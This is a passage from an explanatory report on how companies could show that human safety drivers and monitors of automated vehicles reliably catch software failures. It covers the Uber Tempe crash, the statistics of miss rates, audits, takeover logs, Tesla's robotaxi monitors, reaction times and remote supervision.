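In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors consultant Marc Green argues that the NTSB ranked the causes of the crash in the wrong order. He says that uneventful laps of the same route inevitably reduced the driver's vigilance, and that the NTSB recognised this but "inexplicably" named her as the probable cause and Uber as merely a contributor. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it attributes the fault to the driver's state of mind.

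Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, came close to this view when he called the actions of both the driver and the automated system "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*). Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the work would be for drivers, according to Streetsblog California (2019).

Green goes too far in writing "inevitably." Declining vigilance can explain why a driver's eyes wander after half an hour, but this driver put her phone in the console before the trip and had the show playing from the start. Many of her colleagues drove the same dull route, and there is no evidence that most of them did the same. The 73 laps may have convinced her that it was safe, but she could still have chosen not to watch.

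The argument against Uber is stronger when applied to all the drivers together. If only one driver in 100 would watch a phone when nobody checked, there would be a 92% chance of at least one such driver among the 254 in Tempe. A company should therefore expect some drivers to pick up a phone, as employees did in Google's early trial. Uber had already caught 18 drivers doing so, and it could have predicted that someone would be distracted, though not which driver or on which night.

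These two explanations are compatible. The driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and Uber could have made it much less likely by checking its recordings, keeping a second person in the car or leaving Volvo's functions on. The second explanation is more useful to a company deciding what to change, because the company can't guarantee that every driver will always make the right choice. Koopman and Osyk's condition also puts the burden on the company, which must show that its supervisors stay alert.

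The Tempe crash shows that a clean disciplinary record, three weeks of training and a ban on phones are not always enough to keep a driver attentive. Because Uber lacked several safeguards at once, the crash does not show how much each one would have reduced the risk. It also does not show how common such lapses were at other companies, where a similar driver may have avoided a crash only by luck.

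The Tempe crash is a poor basis for estimating a crash rate. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is about 160 times the average rate for American drivers, but the comparison is unfair because it counts only the route where somebody died. A day before the crash, the same calculation would have given a death rate of zero, even though the software, the driver and the unwatched recordings were the same.

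## What would prove that a safety driver is exceptional

A company that calls its safety drivers exceptional needs evidence of how likely they are to miss a dangerous failure, which is much harder to collect than a list of hiring standards and courses. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber could truthfully have said that its driver had passed a background check, finished three weeks of training and completed the route 73 times, but those facts would not have been enough to tell how likely she was to miss such a failure.

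### Stating the claim

"Our safety drivers are exceptional" can mean that they do the job better than other people would, or well enough to make testing safe. Even the best crew in the industry could miss too many failures for testing to be safe, while an ordinary crew could be good enough if its vehicle rarely fails.

A claim that somebody could test would look more like this:

> The 100 safety drivers in this crew miss fewer than one in 50 of the dangerous failures of software version 12 when supervising it on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, for up to an hour at a time.

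Under this wording, results from version 9 or from the first ten minutes of a shift would not be enough evidence for the company to use. Neither would a count of easy takeovers, such as driving around a parked car.

The claim is also about the crew's average. If 99 drivers never missed a failure and the remaining driver missed one in ten, the crew would still average one miss in 1,000. A company can't use the crew's average to vouch for any particular driver.

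A crew at the threshold of one miss in 50 would match the human benchmark if the vehicle had one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles. A crew that missed only one in 1,000 would be 20 times as reliable and would better deserve the word "exceptional".

### From "selected, trained and monitored" to "reliable"

A company cannot prove that its safety drivers are exceptionally reliable by showing that it selects them carefully, trains them thoroughly and monitors them constantly. It could do all three and still have drivers who are not exceptionally reliable.

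Selection mostly keeps out people who would be obviously dangerous, skills fade after training, and monitoring can't show whether a driver who is watching the road will act in time.

The argument also holds only if people who pass all these checks miss very few dangerous failures. Companies tend not to state this premise, and none of the research described so far tested it in a professional crew.

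Suppose that ordinary motorists in the driver's seat would miss 10% of dangerous failures, that selection cuts misses by a quarter, and that training and monitoring each halve what remains. The crew would then miss about 1.9% of failures, or one in 53. That would be just low enough for a vehicle with one failure every 10,000 miles, but far above a miss rate of one in 1,000. If ordinary motorists would miss 40%, the same measures would leave the crew missing 7.5%. So besides evidence that each measure helps, the company needs to know what share of failures its drivers would miss without these measures, and it could find that out only by measuring misses directly.

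### What an audit can show

An independent audit is more convincing than a company's own description of its programme. In December 2021, Argo AI (2021) announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how it selected, trained and oversaw its safety drivers. The auditors concluded that Argo met the AVSC best practice and SAE J3018, and in some cases exceeded them. No American law required an audit before testing, so Argo deserves some credit for requesting one.

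The table lists some of what the auditors examined, along with a result that would show whether each procedure worked.

| Procedure at Argo AI | Result that would show whether it worked |
|---|---|
| Checks on criminal record, education, employment and driving record, with a ten-panel drug screen and an alcohol test | Whether drivers hired under strict criteria miss fewer failures than those hired under looser ones |
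| A four-week course with classroom teaching, track training, fault injection and evaluations on the road | The share of unexpected faults that drivers miss several months after the course |
| A break of at least 15 minutes every two hours | Misses just before a break compared with misses just after one |
| A dashboard camera that tracks the driver's gaze and triggers alerts | The share of real lapses it detects, and how many of its alerts are false |
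| Recertification every year, lasting several days | Drivers' scores at the start of recertification, before they have practised |

Argo AI's announcement gives none of these results. For example, the company's ten-panel drug screen goes beyond the five-panel test AVSC recommends, but drug screening does not measure how often sober drivers miss a failure.

The auditors could hardly have certified a low miss probability by checking Argo against these documents. AVSC's best practice sets no maximum miss rate. It suggests that American states ask companies for a summary of their training and compare it with the document, which checks what a company does rather than how well its drivers perform.

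AVSC suggests that companies judge their training programmes internally by trainees' reactions, learning and behaviour, and by the outcomes that follow. It also recommends that companies review at least once a year how they qualify drivers. An audit that published the training outcomes would be much stronger evidence than one that confirmed the reviews took place.

Auditors can go further by watching people work. In 2025 TÜV SÜD auditors spent several days on site at Waymo. Waymo (2025) reported that they had found Fleet Response, its programme for assisting driverless cars remotely, consistent with a different AVSC best practice. A visit like that can reveal that staff ignore a written rule, but it is far too short to measure rare misses. If auditors accompanied ten safety drivers for three days, and each drove 100 miles a day, they would observe 3,000 miles of driving. At a rate of one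 dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, they would probably see none.

Audits are still useful because they can find missing safeguards before a crash happens. Uber could not document how often its managers checked drivers' videos, and an auditor who asked for those records in early 2018 would have discovered the problem. Although failing an audit is a good reason to doubt a crew, passing is only weak evidence that the crew is exceptional.

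### How many failures a company would need

Suppose a crew faces *n* dangerous failures and misses none of them. If its true miss probability is *p*, and each failure is an independent trial, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest value that remains plausible:

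95% upper bound on the miss probability ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a crew catches all of 100 failures, its true miss probability could still plausibly be as high as 3%. To support a claim that the crew misses only one failure in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 failures without a miss.

| Claimed miss probability | Failures needed without a miss | Miles, at one failure every 1,000 | Miles, at one failure every 10,000 | Miles, at one failure every 100,000 |
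|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 150,000 | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million |

A safety driver who supervises for 1,000 hours a year at 20 miles per hour covers 20,000 miles, so a crew of 100 covers two million. At one failure every 10,000 miles, the crew would need 15 years to collect 3,000 failures. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 failures, or more than 23 years. If the company updated its software every week, the crew would supervise nearly 800 versions in the first 15 years, so the record would not describe any single version.

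The crew could test the more modest claim in nine months, the time needed to collect 150 failures. But it would have to miss considerably fewer than one in 50 to have a good chance of catching them all. A crew that missed one in 200 on average would have slightly less than an even chance, while one that missed one in 500 would succeed about three times out of four.

The distance needed to show that a vehicle and its crew together match the human benchmark of 500,000 miles does not depend on how often the vehicle fails. If the vehicle fails once every 1,000 miles, the crew must miss at most one failure in 500, which takes 1,500 failures to show. If it fails once every 10,000 miles, the crew must miss at most one in 50, which takes 150 failures to show. Both come to 1.5 million miles, three times the benchmark. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016)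 uses the same rule of thumb for testing a fully automated vehicle, at least about three times the distance between crashes.

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. At the American death rate given earlier, the same rule would require about 270 million miles without a death to show that a test programme was no deadlier than ordinary driving. The crew of 100 would take about 135 years to drive that far.

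### Why the failures must be representative

The formula assumes that each failure is a fair sample of those the crew will face later. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object to this assumption in statistical arguments for automated-vehicle safety because some failures are neither random nor independent. Long road tests can therefore miss the unusual cases that matter most.

The same objection applies to safety drivers. If a crew caught all 3,000 of its car's failures, but 2,000 of them happened at one badly mapped junction, the drivers would have learned to expect trouble there. Their perfect record would be weak evidence that they could catch a failure on a street where the car had always driven well.

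Koopman and colleagues also point out that software that passes a set of tests may still have bugs those tests can't find. Likewise, a safety driver who passes every steering drill may still fail to notice a car that doesn't yield.

Combining results from several stages of testing can also hide a decline in supervision. Suppose the crew drives two million miles with an early vehicle that fails every 1,000 miles, and then two million with a later version that fails every 10,000. As in the earlier example, the drivers miss 1% of failures in the first stage (20 of 2,000) and 20% in the second (40 of 200). The combined miss rate is 2.7%, although the crew now misses 20%. Most failures in a combined record come from early versions, which people find easiest to supervise. The company should therefore report misses separately for each stage of development, even though this leaves fewer failures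 in each group.

### Perfect scores by luck

Individual records are even easier to misread. Suppose 100 equally skilled safety drivers each miss 5% of events. The chance that a given driver passes 20 drills in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 36 of the 100 will have a perfect record by luck alone.

If the company calls the 36 drivers with perfect scores exceptional and gives them another 20 drills, only about 13 will score perfectly again, even though the others will not have become any worse.

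A real crew probably includes some drivers who are better than the rest. Suppose ten drivers miss 1% of events and the other 90 miss 5%.

| Drivers | Number in the crew | Perfect after 20 drills | Perfect after 40 drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 1% | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Miss 5% | 90 | 32 | 12 |

After 20 drills, only eight of the 40 perfect scorers belong to the better group. Even after 40 drills, most perfect scorers are ordinary drivers who got lucky. A score of 20 out of 20 helps rule out very poor performance, but a driver who earned it could plausibly miss up to 14% of events.

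A company can reduce this problem by choosing its best drivers with one set of drills and measuring them with a new set. It should not quote the scores from the first set, because luck will have inflated them. It also needs to count the drivers who left or failed, since quietly removing everyone who missed a fault will make a crew's record look better.

Showing that the crew is better than ordinary motorists would take much less data than proving a rate of one in 1,000. If ordinary motorists missed 10% of staged failures and safety drivers missed 5%, a company would need about 435 failures in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But outperforming ordinary motorists would not make a 5% miss rate safe enough.

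### Where the evidence could come from

A company has five main sources of evidence about misses, and each has its own bias.

| Source | What it can measure | Main bias | Effect on drivers' apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills on a closed course | Responses to a known fault in a real car | Drivers expect something to happen | Usually too high |
| Simulator sessions | Responses to dangerous faults, including late in a session | Nobody can get hurt, and the sense of motion is weak | Too high or too low |
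| Takeover logs | Interventions in real traffic | Many takeovers were unnecessary, and a missed failure may leave no takeover to count | Too high |
| Near misses | Close calls that drivers or the car's sensors recorded | Luck and other road users decide which errors become crashes | Too high or too low |
| Simulation without the takeover | Which takeovers really prevented a crash | The result depends on how the simulated car and road users behave | Too high or too low |

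Takeover logs contain the most events and are the easiest to misuse. Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* reports that nine companies recorded 2,578 disengagements in California in 2016, and none led to an accident. Someone who treated every disengagement as a dangerous failure would misuse these figures by concluding that safety drivers miss at most about one failure in 860.

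That would be a mistake. Companies had to report hardware and software faults, as well as cases where the driver only anticipated a problem, and many of these would not have caused a crash. If one in 50 would have, the record contains only about 52 dangerous failures, and the upper bound rises to nearly 6%. Even this figure is too favourable to the drivers, because failures they never noticed may not appear in the log.

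*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows how much filtering a takeover log needs. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 people using driver assistance in their own cars. After removing clips in which, for example, the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, they kept 6,206, or 38%. Most of the remaining takeovers were probably not emergencies either.

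The moment when the system disengages is also an unreliable point from which to time a driver's reaction. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before then.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they give a company earlier warning. To find them, engineers can calculate the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. Wang and Zhou did this for 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after disengagement rather than the five seconds before. A recording that stops at disengagement would leave out the most dangerous moment in most of these cases. The study covered ordinary car owners, so the percentage may differ for safety drivers.

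Some near misses should count as failures by the safety driver. If the test car pulls out in front of a cyclist and the safety driver does nothing, the driver has failed even if the cyclist swerves and nobody is hurt. But a company can't estimate the number of crashes from the number of near misses unless it knows how often such incidents end in a crash, and it will have few crashes to work that out from.

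### Simulating what would have happened

To find out which takeovers mattered, engineers can simulate the same few seconds without the safety driver. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Start from the recording a few seconds before the takeover.
2. Load the version of the software that was driving at the time.
3. Remove the driver's braking and steering, and let the simulated car continue.
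4. Decide how other road users will respond, for instance by keeping to their recorded paths or by braking when the car gets close.
5. Repeat the simulation with small changes in speed, position and timing, and count how many runs end in a collision.

Suppose a crew made 1,000 takeovers in a year and failed to prevent two crashes. A manager who counted every takeover as a success would report two misses in 1,002, or about one in 500. If simulation showed that only 40 of the takeovers had prevented a crash, the crew would have missed two of 42 dangerous failures, or about one in 21. With so few events, the crew's true miss probability could plausibly be as high as 14%.

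The assumptions in the fourth step can change the miss rate substantially. If the engineers assumed that other road users never react, the simulation might show that drivers prevented 100 crashes instead of 40. The miss rate would then fall from one in 21 to one in 51, even though the drivers had done nothing differently. The company should therefore set these assumptions before it sees the results, and report how much the miss rate changes under different assumptions.

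The simulation also needs realistic sensor data. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton explains that once an automated driving system steers differently from the person who made a recording, the recording no longer shows what the car's sensors would have detected, so engineers have to simulate the data. In 2018 he considered this almost impossible to do perfectly for radar and lidar. Better simulators may have reduced the problem since then, but a failure caused by glare or a poor radar reflection is still hard to simulate.

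A company can check its simulator against cases in which nobody intervened. If the simulated car behaves like the real one in thousands of ordinary encounters, the simulator's predictions about the takeovers become more believable. Ordinary encounters are less extreme than emergencies, though, so this check can't prove those predictions are right.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, shows how little outsiders can learn from a crash record about the people on board. The service began in June 2025 with employees called safety monitors in the cars. According to Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, the monitors sat in the front passenger seat in Austin, while Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service kept a human driver. Electrek reports that monitors moved to the driver's seat for highway trips. Engadget's *New crash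 data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor "behind the wheel" in two of the Austin crashes, which conflicts with the other accounts unless those trips were exceptions.

According to TechSpot, monitors in the passenger seat could override the car with a kill switch. They had no wheel or pedals, so their performance is only indirect evidence about safety drivers.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Tesla at first withheld its crash descriptions as confidential. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the descriptions Tesla later released, which cover July 2025 to March 2026. A monitor was on board in every case. Two crashes caused minor injuries, one of which required hospital treatment.

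| What happened | Crashes | Whether the monitor may have missed a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi while it was stationary or creeping forward | 7 | Unlikely |
| The robotaxi hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb or a parked tow truck | 5 | Quite possible |
| A remote operator drove the robotaxi into a fence or a construction barricade | 2 | Unclear, because a person was already driving |
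| A car reversed into the robotaxi, a dog ran into its path, or a punctured tyre hit a kerb | 3 | Possible, but hard to judge |

At most a minority of these crashes seem to have been clear failures by a monitor. In the tow truck collision, the car's left mirror hit the truck's bed at 4 mph. A monitor in the right-hand seat would have had a poor view of the gap between the mirror and the truck, so even this crash may reflect the seating arrangement more than the monitor.

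The crash rate includes all these events. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's estimate that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is a fair reason for concern about the service, but Tesla's crash count includes a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stationary car, and the estimate for average drivers might not include such events.

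### Why the crash rate cannot reveal the monitors' reliability

Suppose the five collisions with objects were the only dangerous failures that the monitors missed, and that they happened over roughly 800,000 miles. That would be one missed failure every 160,000 miles. Under the combined failure model, any of the following would produce that rate:

| Distance between dangerous failures | Share that monitors missed |
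|---|---|
| 160 miles | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,600 miles | 1 in 100 |
| 16,000 miles | 1 in 10 |
| 160,000 miles | All of them |

The same crash rate could result from superb monitors supervising very poor software or from monitors who prevented nothing, because the crash rate is the rate of dangerous software failures multiplied by the share that the monitors did not stop. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many dangerous failures the monitors stopped.

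Tesla's software made errors that did not end in crashes. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* mentions videos of robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, which led NHTSA to contact the company within weeks of the launch. Fortune (2025) reported a near accident with an oncoming train, which a critic of the service took as proof that Tesla still needed monitors. These incidents show that the cars needed supervision, but they don't show what share of the cars' failures the monitors caught. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* accurately says that the monitors had prevented "an unknown number of crashes".

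The same gap affects the remote operators. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash under remote control in Houston and noted that nobody can calculate these operators' crash rate because Tesla does not disclose how often they intervene.

Driverless cars might provide a useful comparison, since their crash rate shows how often the software fails with nobody on board to stop it. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter Motorhead (2026) counted 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to September 2026, after Tesla began removing monitors in January. That is about one crash every 83,000 miles, compared with one every 57,000 in Fortune's figures for cars with monitors.

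Dividing one rate by the other would imply that the monitors missed 146% of failures, which is impossible. Most likely the software, streets and traffic had changed between the two periods, and many of the crashes had nothing to do with a monitor's attention. Monitors could also have caused crashes by stopping the car suddenly, although none of the 17 descriptions suggests this. For a fair comparison, Tesla would have to run cars with and without monitors, using the same software on similar roads over the same months. Running cars without monitors before Tesla knew whether this was safe would put the public at risk, so counting and simulating the monitors' interventions would be better.

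### What a credible safety case would contain

In a presentation on automated vehicles, Koopman (2021) illustrates the structure of a safety case with the claim that a system avoids pedestrians. The argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres around them. This leads to smaller claims, for instance that it will stop if it can't get around them, and each needs its own tests, analysis or simulation.

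Koopman also describes safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, uses them to link what happens on the road to the safety case. They suit safety drivers well because a crew's reliability can decline for a long time without causing a crash.

Koopman and Osyk's three conditions provide most of the structure for a case about safety drivers, but the case also needs a fourth claim that connects those conditions to a number.

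| Claim | Evidence | Indicator that the claim may have stopped being true |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers are alert when a failure happens | Camera recordings of whole shifts, with checks by human raters | Long glances away or signs of drowsiness become more common |
| Drivers respond correctly | Unannounced and varied faults in long simulator sessions, scored by rules set in advance | Drivers miss more faults, or take over more often when the car is driving correctly |
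| People can supervise this vehicle's failures | A record of failures by type, frequency and time available to respond | An update introduces a new kind of failure, or failures become much rarer |
| The crew misses fewer than one in 50 dangerous failures | Crashes, near misses and simulated takeovers on the road, compared with results in the simulator | The upper bound on recent misses rises above one in 50 |

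When failures become rarer, drivers may stop paying attention, which is a reason for caution about the third claim. Koopman (2019) therefore argues that a test vehicle's failures should follow a pattern "appropriate" for the people supervising it, rather than just being rare.

The last claim depends on combining sources with different biases. At one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, the crew of 100 would face about 200 real failures a year, plus about 100 staged ones if the company ran the simulator programme suggested earlier. If the crew missed none of the real failures, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5%, or one in 67. That would support the claim, provided the simulations had correctly identified the 200 failures.

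The simulator results would then serve as a check. If drivers missed 1% of staged faults, the two sources would roughly agree. If they missed 8%, the company would have to find out why before relying on the better figure. Drivers might take the simulator less seriously than real traffic, or the engineers might have counted too many harmless takeovers as prevented crashes.

A credible case would also include the results that weaken it. Outsiders need to know how many drivers started the programme and how many remained, every fault the drivers missed, and any result the company excluded, with the reason. People who do not depend on the test programme's success should score the ambiguous events. If the company wants to call its crew exceptional rather than adequate, it should also report how ordinary motorists or another company's drivers scored on the same faults.

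Finally, the company should decide in advance what it will do when an indicator worsens. It might give drivers more frequent breaks, return to an earlier version of the software or put a second person back in every car. If the upper bound on misses rises above the limit, it should stop testing on public roads until it has evidence that the crew is reliable enough again.

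## What no safety driver can be trained to do

Even a crew with an excellent record will miss some failures, because some leave too little time for anyone to prevent the crash. Careful hiring, practice and shorter shifts can help a driver who looks away, misjudges the car or hesitates, but they can't shorten the car's braking distance or reveal what the software is about to do. A company that treats every miss as a training problem will retrain its drivers when it should change the car or the test.

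### How long a driver can wait

Suppose a test car is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) towards a queue of stopped traffic. The safety driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, slowing the car at 7 m/s².

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The car travels about 27 metres while the driver reacts and 23 metres while it brakes, so it needs about 50 metres to stop.

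If the automated driving system has detected the queue, it will normally brake more gently for comfort. At 3 m/s² the car needs about 53 metres to stop, so it would start to slow down at that distance from the queue. Until then, it may behave exactly as it would if it had not detected the queue.

At 40 mph the car covers the 3.6 metres between those two points in 0.2 seconds, so a driver can wait only about that long to see whether it brakes. That isn't long enough to be sure, because even a car that was braking correctly would have slowed by only 1.3 mph. A driver who waits a full second would hit the queue at about 32 mph.

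The table shows when the driver must begin to react, compared with the moment when the car should start its gentle braking.

| Speed | 1-second reaction | 1.5-second reaction | 2.25-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.1 s before | 0.6 s before | 1.4 s before |
| 30 mph | 0.3 s after | 0.2 s before | 1.0 s before |
| 40 mph | 0.7 s after | 0.2 s after | 0.5 s before |
| 60 mph | 1.6 s after | 1.1 s after | 0.3 s after |

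Surprisingly, the driver has less time to wait before intervening when the car is moving slowly. A slower car can start braking gently much later, but the driver takes just as long to react. Missing a failure at 20 mph is still much less dangerous than missing one at 60 mph.

A wet road makes it harder for the driver to wait and see whether the car will brake. If the tyres had only enough grip for braking at 4 m/s², a driver at 40 mph would need 67 metres to stop and would have to begin reacting three-quarters of a second before the car was due to brake.

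### Whether 1.5 seconds is realistic

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the best summary of how fast people take over. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time from the alert or critical event to the person's first intervention was 2.72 seconds. The average was 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations, 2.14 seconds with Level 2 systems and 2.40 seconds when people had no alert.

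Safety drivers should be faster than this, because participants in these studies had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Participants were also about a second faster on their second takeover in the same experiment. In the simplest case Zhang and colleagues mention, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for an obvious red stop sign. An alert professional might therefore manage 1.5 seconds, but that is optimistic for an unexpected failure late in a shift.

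Many responses are slower than the average, so companies also have to plan for those. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied most in the conditions where the average was longest. If a driver usually reacts in 1.5 seconds but sometimes takes 2.25, the company has to allow for 2.25 seconds.

Alerts help people take over faster, though estimates of how much differ. In experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without an alert, Zhang and colleagues found that the alert cut takeover time by 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, estimates the reduction at 64.7%. A safety driver gets no alert when the car fails silently.

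Reacting quickly isn't enough if the driver starts late. Louw reports that starting to avoid the hazard too late predicted whether people crashed, but a long takeover time did not. A driver who calmly begins to brake 60 metres from a hazard is safer than one who brakes very quickly at 30 metres.

### Why people wait for the car to brake

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, tested what happens when people expect a car to brake and it doesn't. In a simulator, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for the vehicle ahead, and then with adaptive cruise control, which does. The van braked six times in each drive, and the adaptive system silently failed two of those times.

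People braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than when they were using ordinary cruise control and knew they had to brake themselves. Afterwards, 27 of the 49 said the first sign of trouble was that the car had not braked as they expected. Another 12 had noticed that they were too close to the van, and nine had not noticed any failure.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared two explanations for the delay. Both start from looming, the way a vehicle appears to grow as you approach it. They measure looming as the rate at which the vehicle's apparent size grows, divided by its apparent size. In their model, the driver gradually builds up evidence that braking is necessary:

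rate of build-up = *k* × (actual looming − expected looming) − *m* + random variation

The driver brakes when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold. *k* is how strongly the driver responds to unexpected looming, and *m* covers all other evidence for or against braking.

One explanation is that drivers expect the looming they would see if the adaptive system were working, so they react only to looming beyond that. The other is that monitoring makes them less alert, which lowers *k*. In the fitted models, *k* fell from 4.8 with ordinary cruise control to 1.6 with the adaptive system. The second explanation fitted the data slightly better, but it needed an extra adjustable value and predicted a pattern that the experiment did not confirm.

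The cause of the delay matters for training. A break might fix a delay caused by low alertness, but if the driver waits because they expect the car to brake, even a rested expert will wait, since that expectation is right almost every time. Experience could even make the problem worse, because a driver who knows exactly how the car brakes has a good reason not to worry until it is late.

These drivers braked sooner at the second failure than at the first, so a recent failure makes people more ready for the next one. But the two failures came minutes apart, and a safety driver may go months between failures.

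### Taking over early or accepting late takeovers

A company can tell its drivers to take over before the car is due to brake, but then its engineers will never see the car stop for a queue. Suppose the car would stop correctly for 9,999 of every 10,000 queues. A driver who always takes over at 60 metres will prevent the one crash. If the driver always waits instead, the engineers will see the 9,999 correct stops, but the driver will probably be too late to prevent the crash.

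Tesla owners face the same choice. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one owner described watching for a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering how the car would turn through it: "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". According to the study, some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, because nobody knows whether the car would have crashed.

The company can ease this conflict by making the car brake earlier, so that the driver can see sooner whether it is stopping. If it braked at 2 m/s² instead of 3, it would begin 80 metres from the queue, and the driver could wait 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. But the car would then not drive quite as the company eventually wants it to.

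The car could also alert the driver to what it has detected. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton suggests playing a sound whenever the software ignores something as a "sensor ghost", or false detection. The driver could then look for a real object before the car was due to brake. This wouldn't help if the sensors had detected nothing, and frequent sounds for harmless ghosts would soon become annoying.

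None of this fully removes the conflict between safety and good data, so the company should decide when drivers must take over instead of leaving each of them to guess. It might let the car approach a foam obstacle on a test track until the last moment, but require drivers on public roads to brake 60 metres from a pedestrian if the car hasn't begun to slow. The company will learn less from the road tests, but its drivers won't have to make the tradeoff themselves.

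### Sudden steering

Unlike a queue, which a driver can see coming, a steering fault may give no sign before the car moves. The drill described earlier used a mild fault, which took 1.8 seconds to push the car across the lane line. A fault six times as strong, accelerating the car sideways at 3 m/s², would push the same car across the line in 0.7 seconds. The car would reach another in the next lane about one second after the fault began, before a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react had moved the wheel.

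*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) used computer simulations to test how much reaction time matters. Simulated drivers who responded to steering faults after one second, the fastest reaction simulated, prevented 77.5% of the crashes, while those who took 2.5 seconds prevented 48% and those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. These percentages depend on the faults chosen, and no real person was driving, but they show that an attentive driver with good reactions can still react too late to prevent a crash.

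Keeping both hands on the wheel should help. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites research by Hussain and colleagues in which people reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it.

A more dependable remedy is to limit how sharply the software can steer, using a separate component that a software error cannot override. The limit can't be very low, because a car going round a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 40 mph needs about 3.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, slightly more than the fault in this example produces. The engineers could limit how quickly the steering changes instead, or make the car take bends more slowly.

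### Hazards that both the car and the driver see poorly

Some hazards are hard for both the sensors and the safety driver to detect. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* tested how well drivers detect hazards, using 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds. They drove through a town by day and after dark, both manually and with a system that steered and controlled the speed. Researchers had told them that the system could not respond to hazards.

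People detected hazards significantly later after dark and were less likely to react to them, particularly when a pedestrian approached from the left. When the system was driving, they were also more likely to wait until a hazard had fully developed, whereas most acted before that point when driving manually.

Practice might help drivers decide where to look, but it can't help them see farther in the dark. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes becomes visible 40 metres away. Even with a 1.5-second reaction and perfect braking, a safety driver travelling at 40 mph needs 50 metres to stop, so the car will hit the pedestrian. The driver could stop in time only at about 34 mph or less.

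Automatic emergency braking may be weak in the same conditions. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional hearing that such systems improve safety but still need to protect pedestrians better at night. The software, the driver and the emergency brake could therefore all be at their worst on the same dark street. A company shouldn't test there at speed just because each of these safeguards works well by day.

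### Supervising from a distance

Some companies would like to move the safety driver out of the car. People use similar names for three quite different jobs.

| Job | What the person does | What happens if the person responds late |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Advises a car that has asked for help | The car should wait safely |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes from a distance | The person may lose control of the car |
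| Remote supervision | Watches a car that is driving itself, and takes over if it errs | The car may crash |

Only remote supervision is equivalent to a safety driver's job. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, says that a remote assistant gives the car information "without taking over and driving the vehicle". The guidance she was describing, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, lists situations that might trigger a request for help. Remote assistance is a normal part of running a driverless fleet. MITRE's *AVRC Operations Centers Report* (2025) includes it among seven critical elements of an operations centre.

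The guidance AVSC issued on 25 August 2026 covers how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. A company could reasonably use it to prepare people to respond to a car's requests for help, but following it would not show that they could stop a car that had failed to detect a pedestrian. A prototype can request help only when it detects a problem, and one purpose of testing is to find out whether it does.

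Remote supervisors face all the difficulties of a safety driver in the car, plus several more. Pictures take time to reach them, and their commands take time to reach the car. At 40 mph, a total delay of 0.2 seconds would use up all the spare time the driver had in the stopping example. A half-second delay would add nine metres to the stopping distance.

Remote safety drivers may see less of the road than a driver in the car would, especially to the sides, and may not hear a siren or feel a tyre burst. If the connection fails, they can do nothing, and the car has to stop safely by itself, an ability the company may still be testing.

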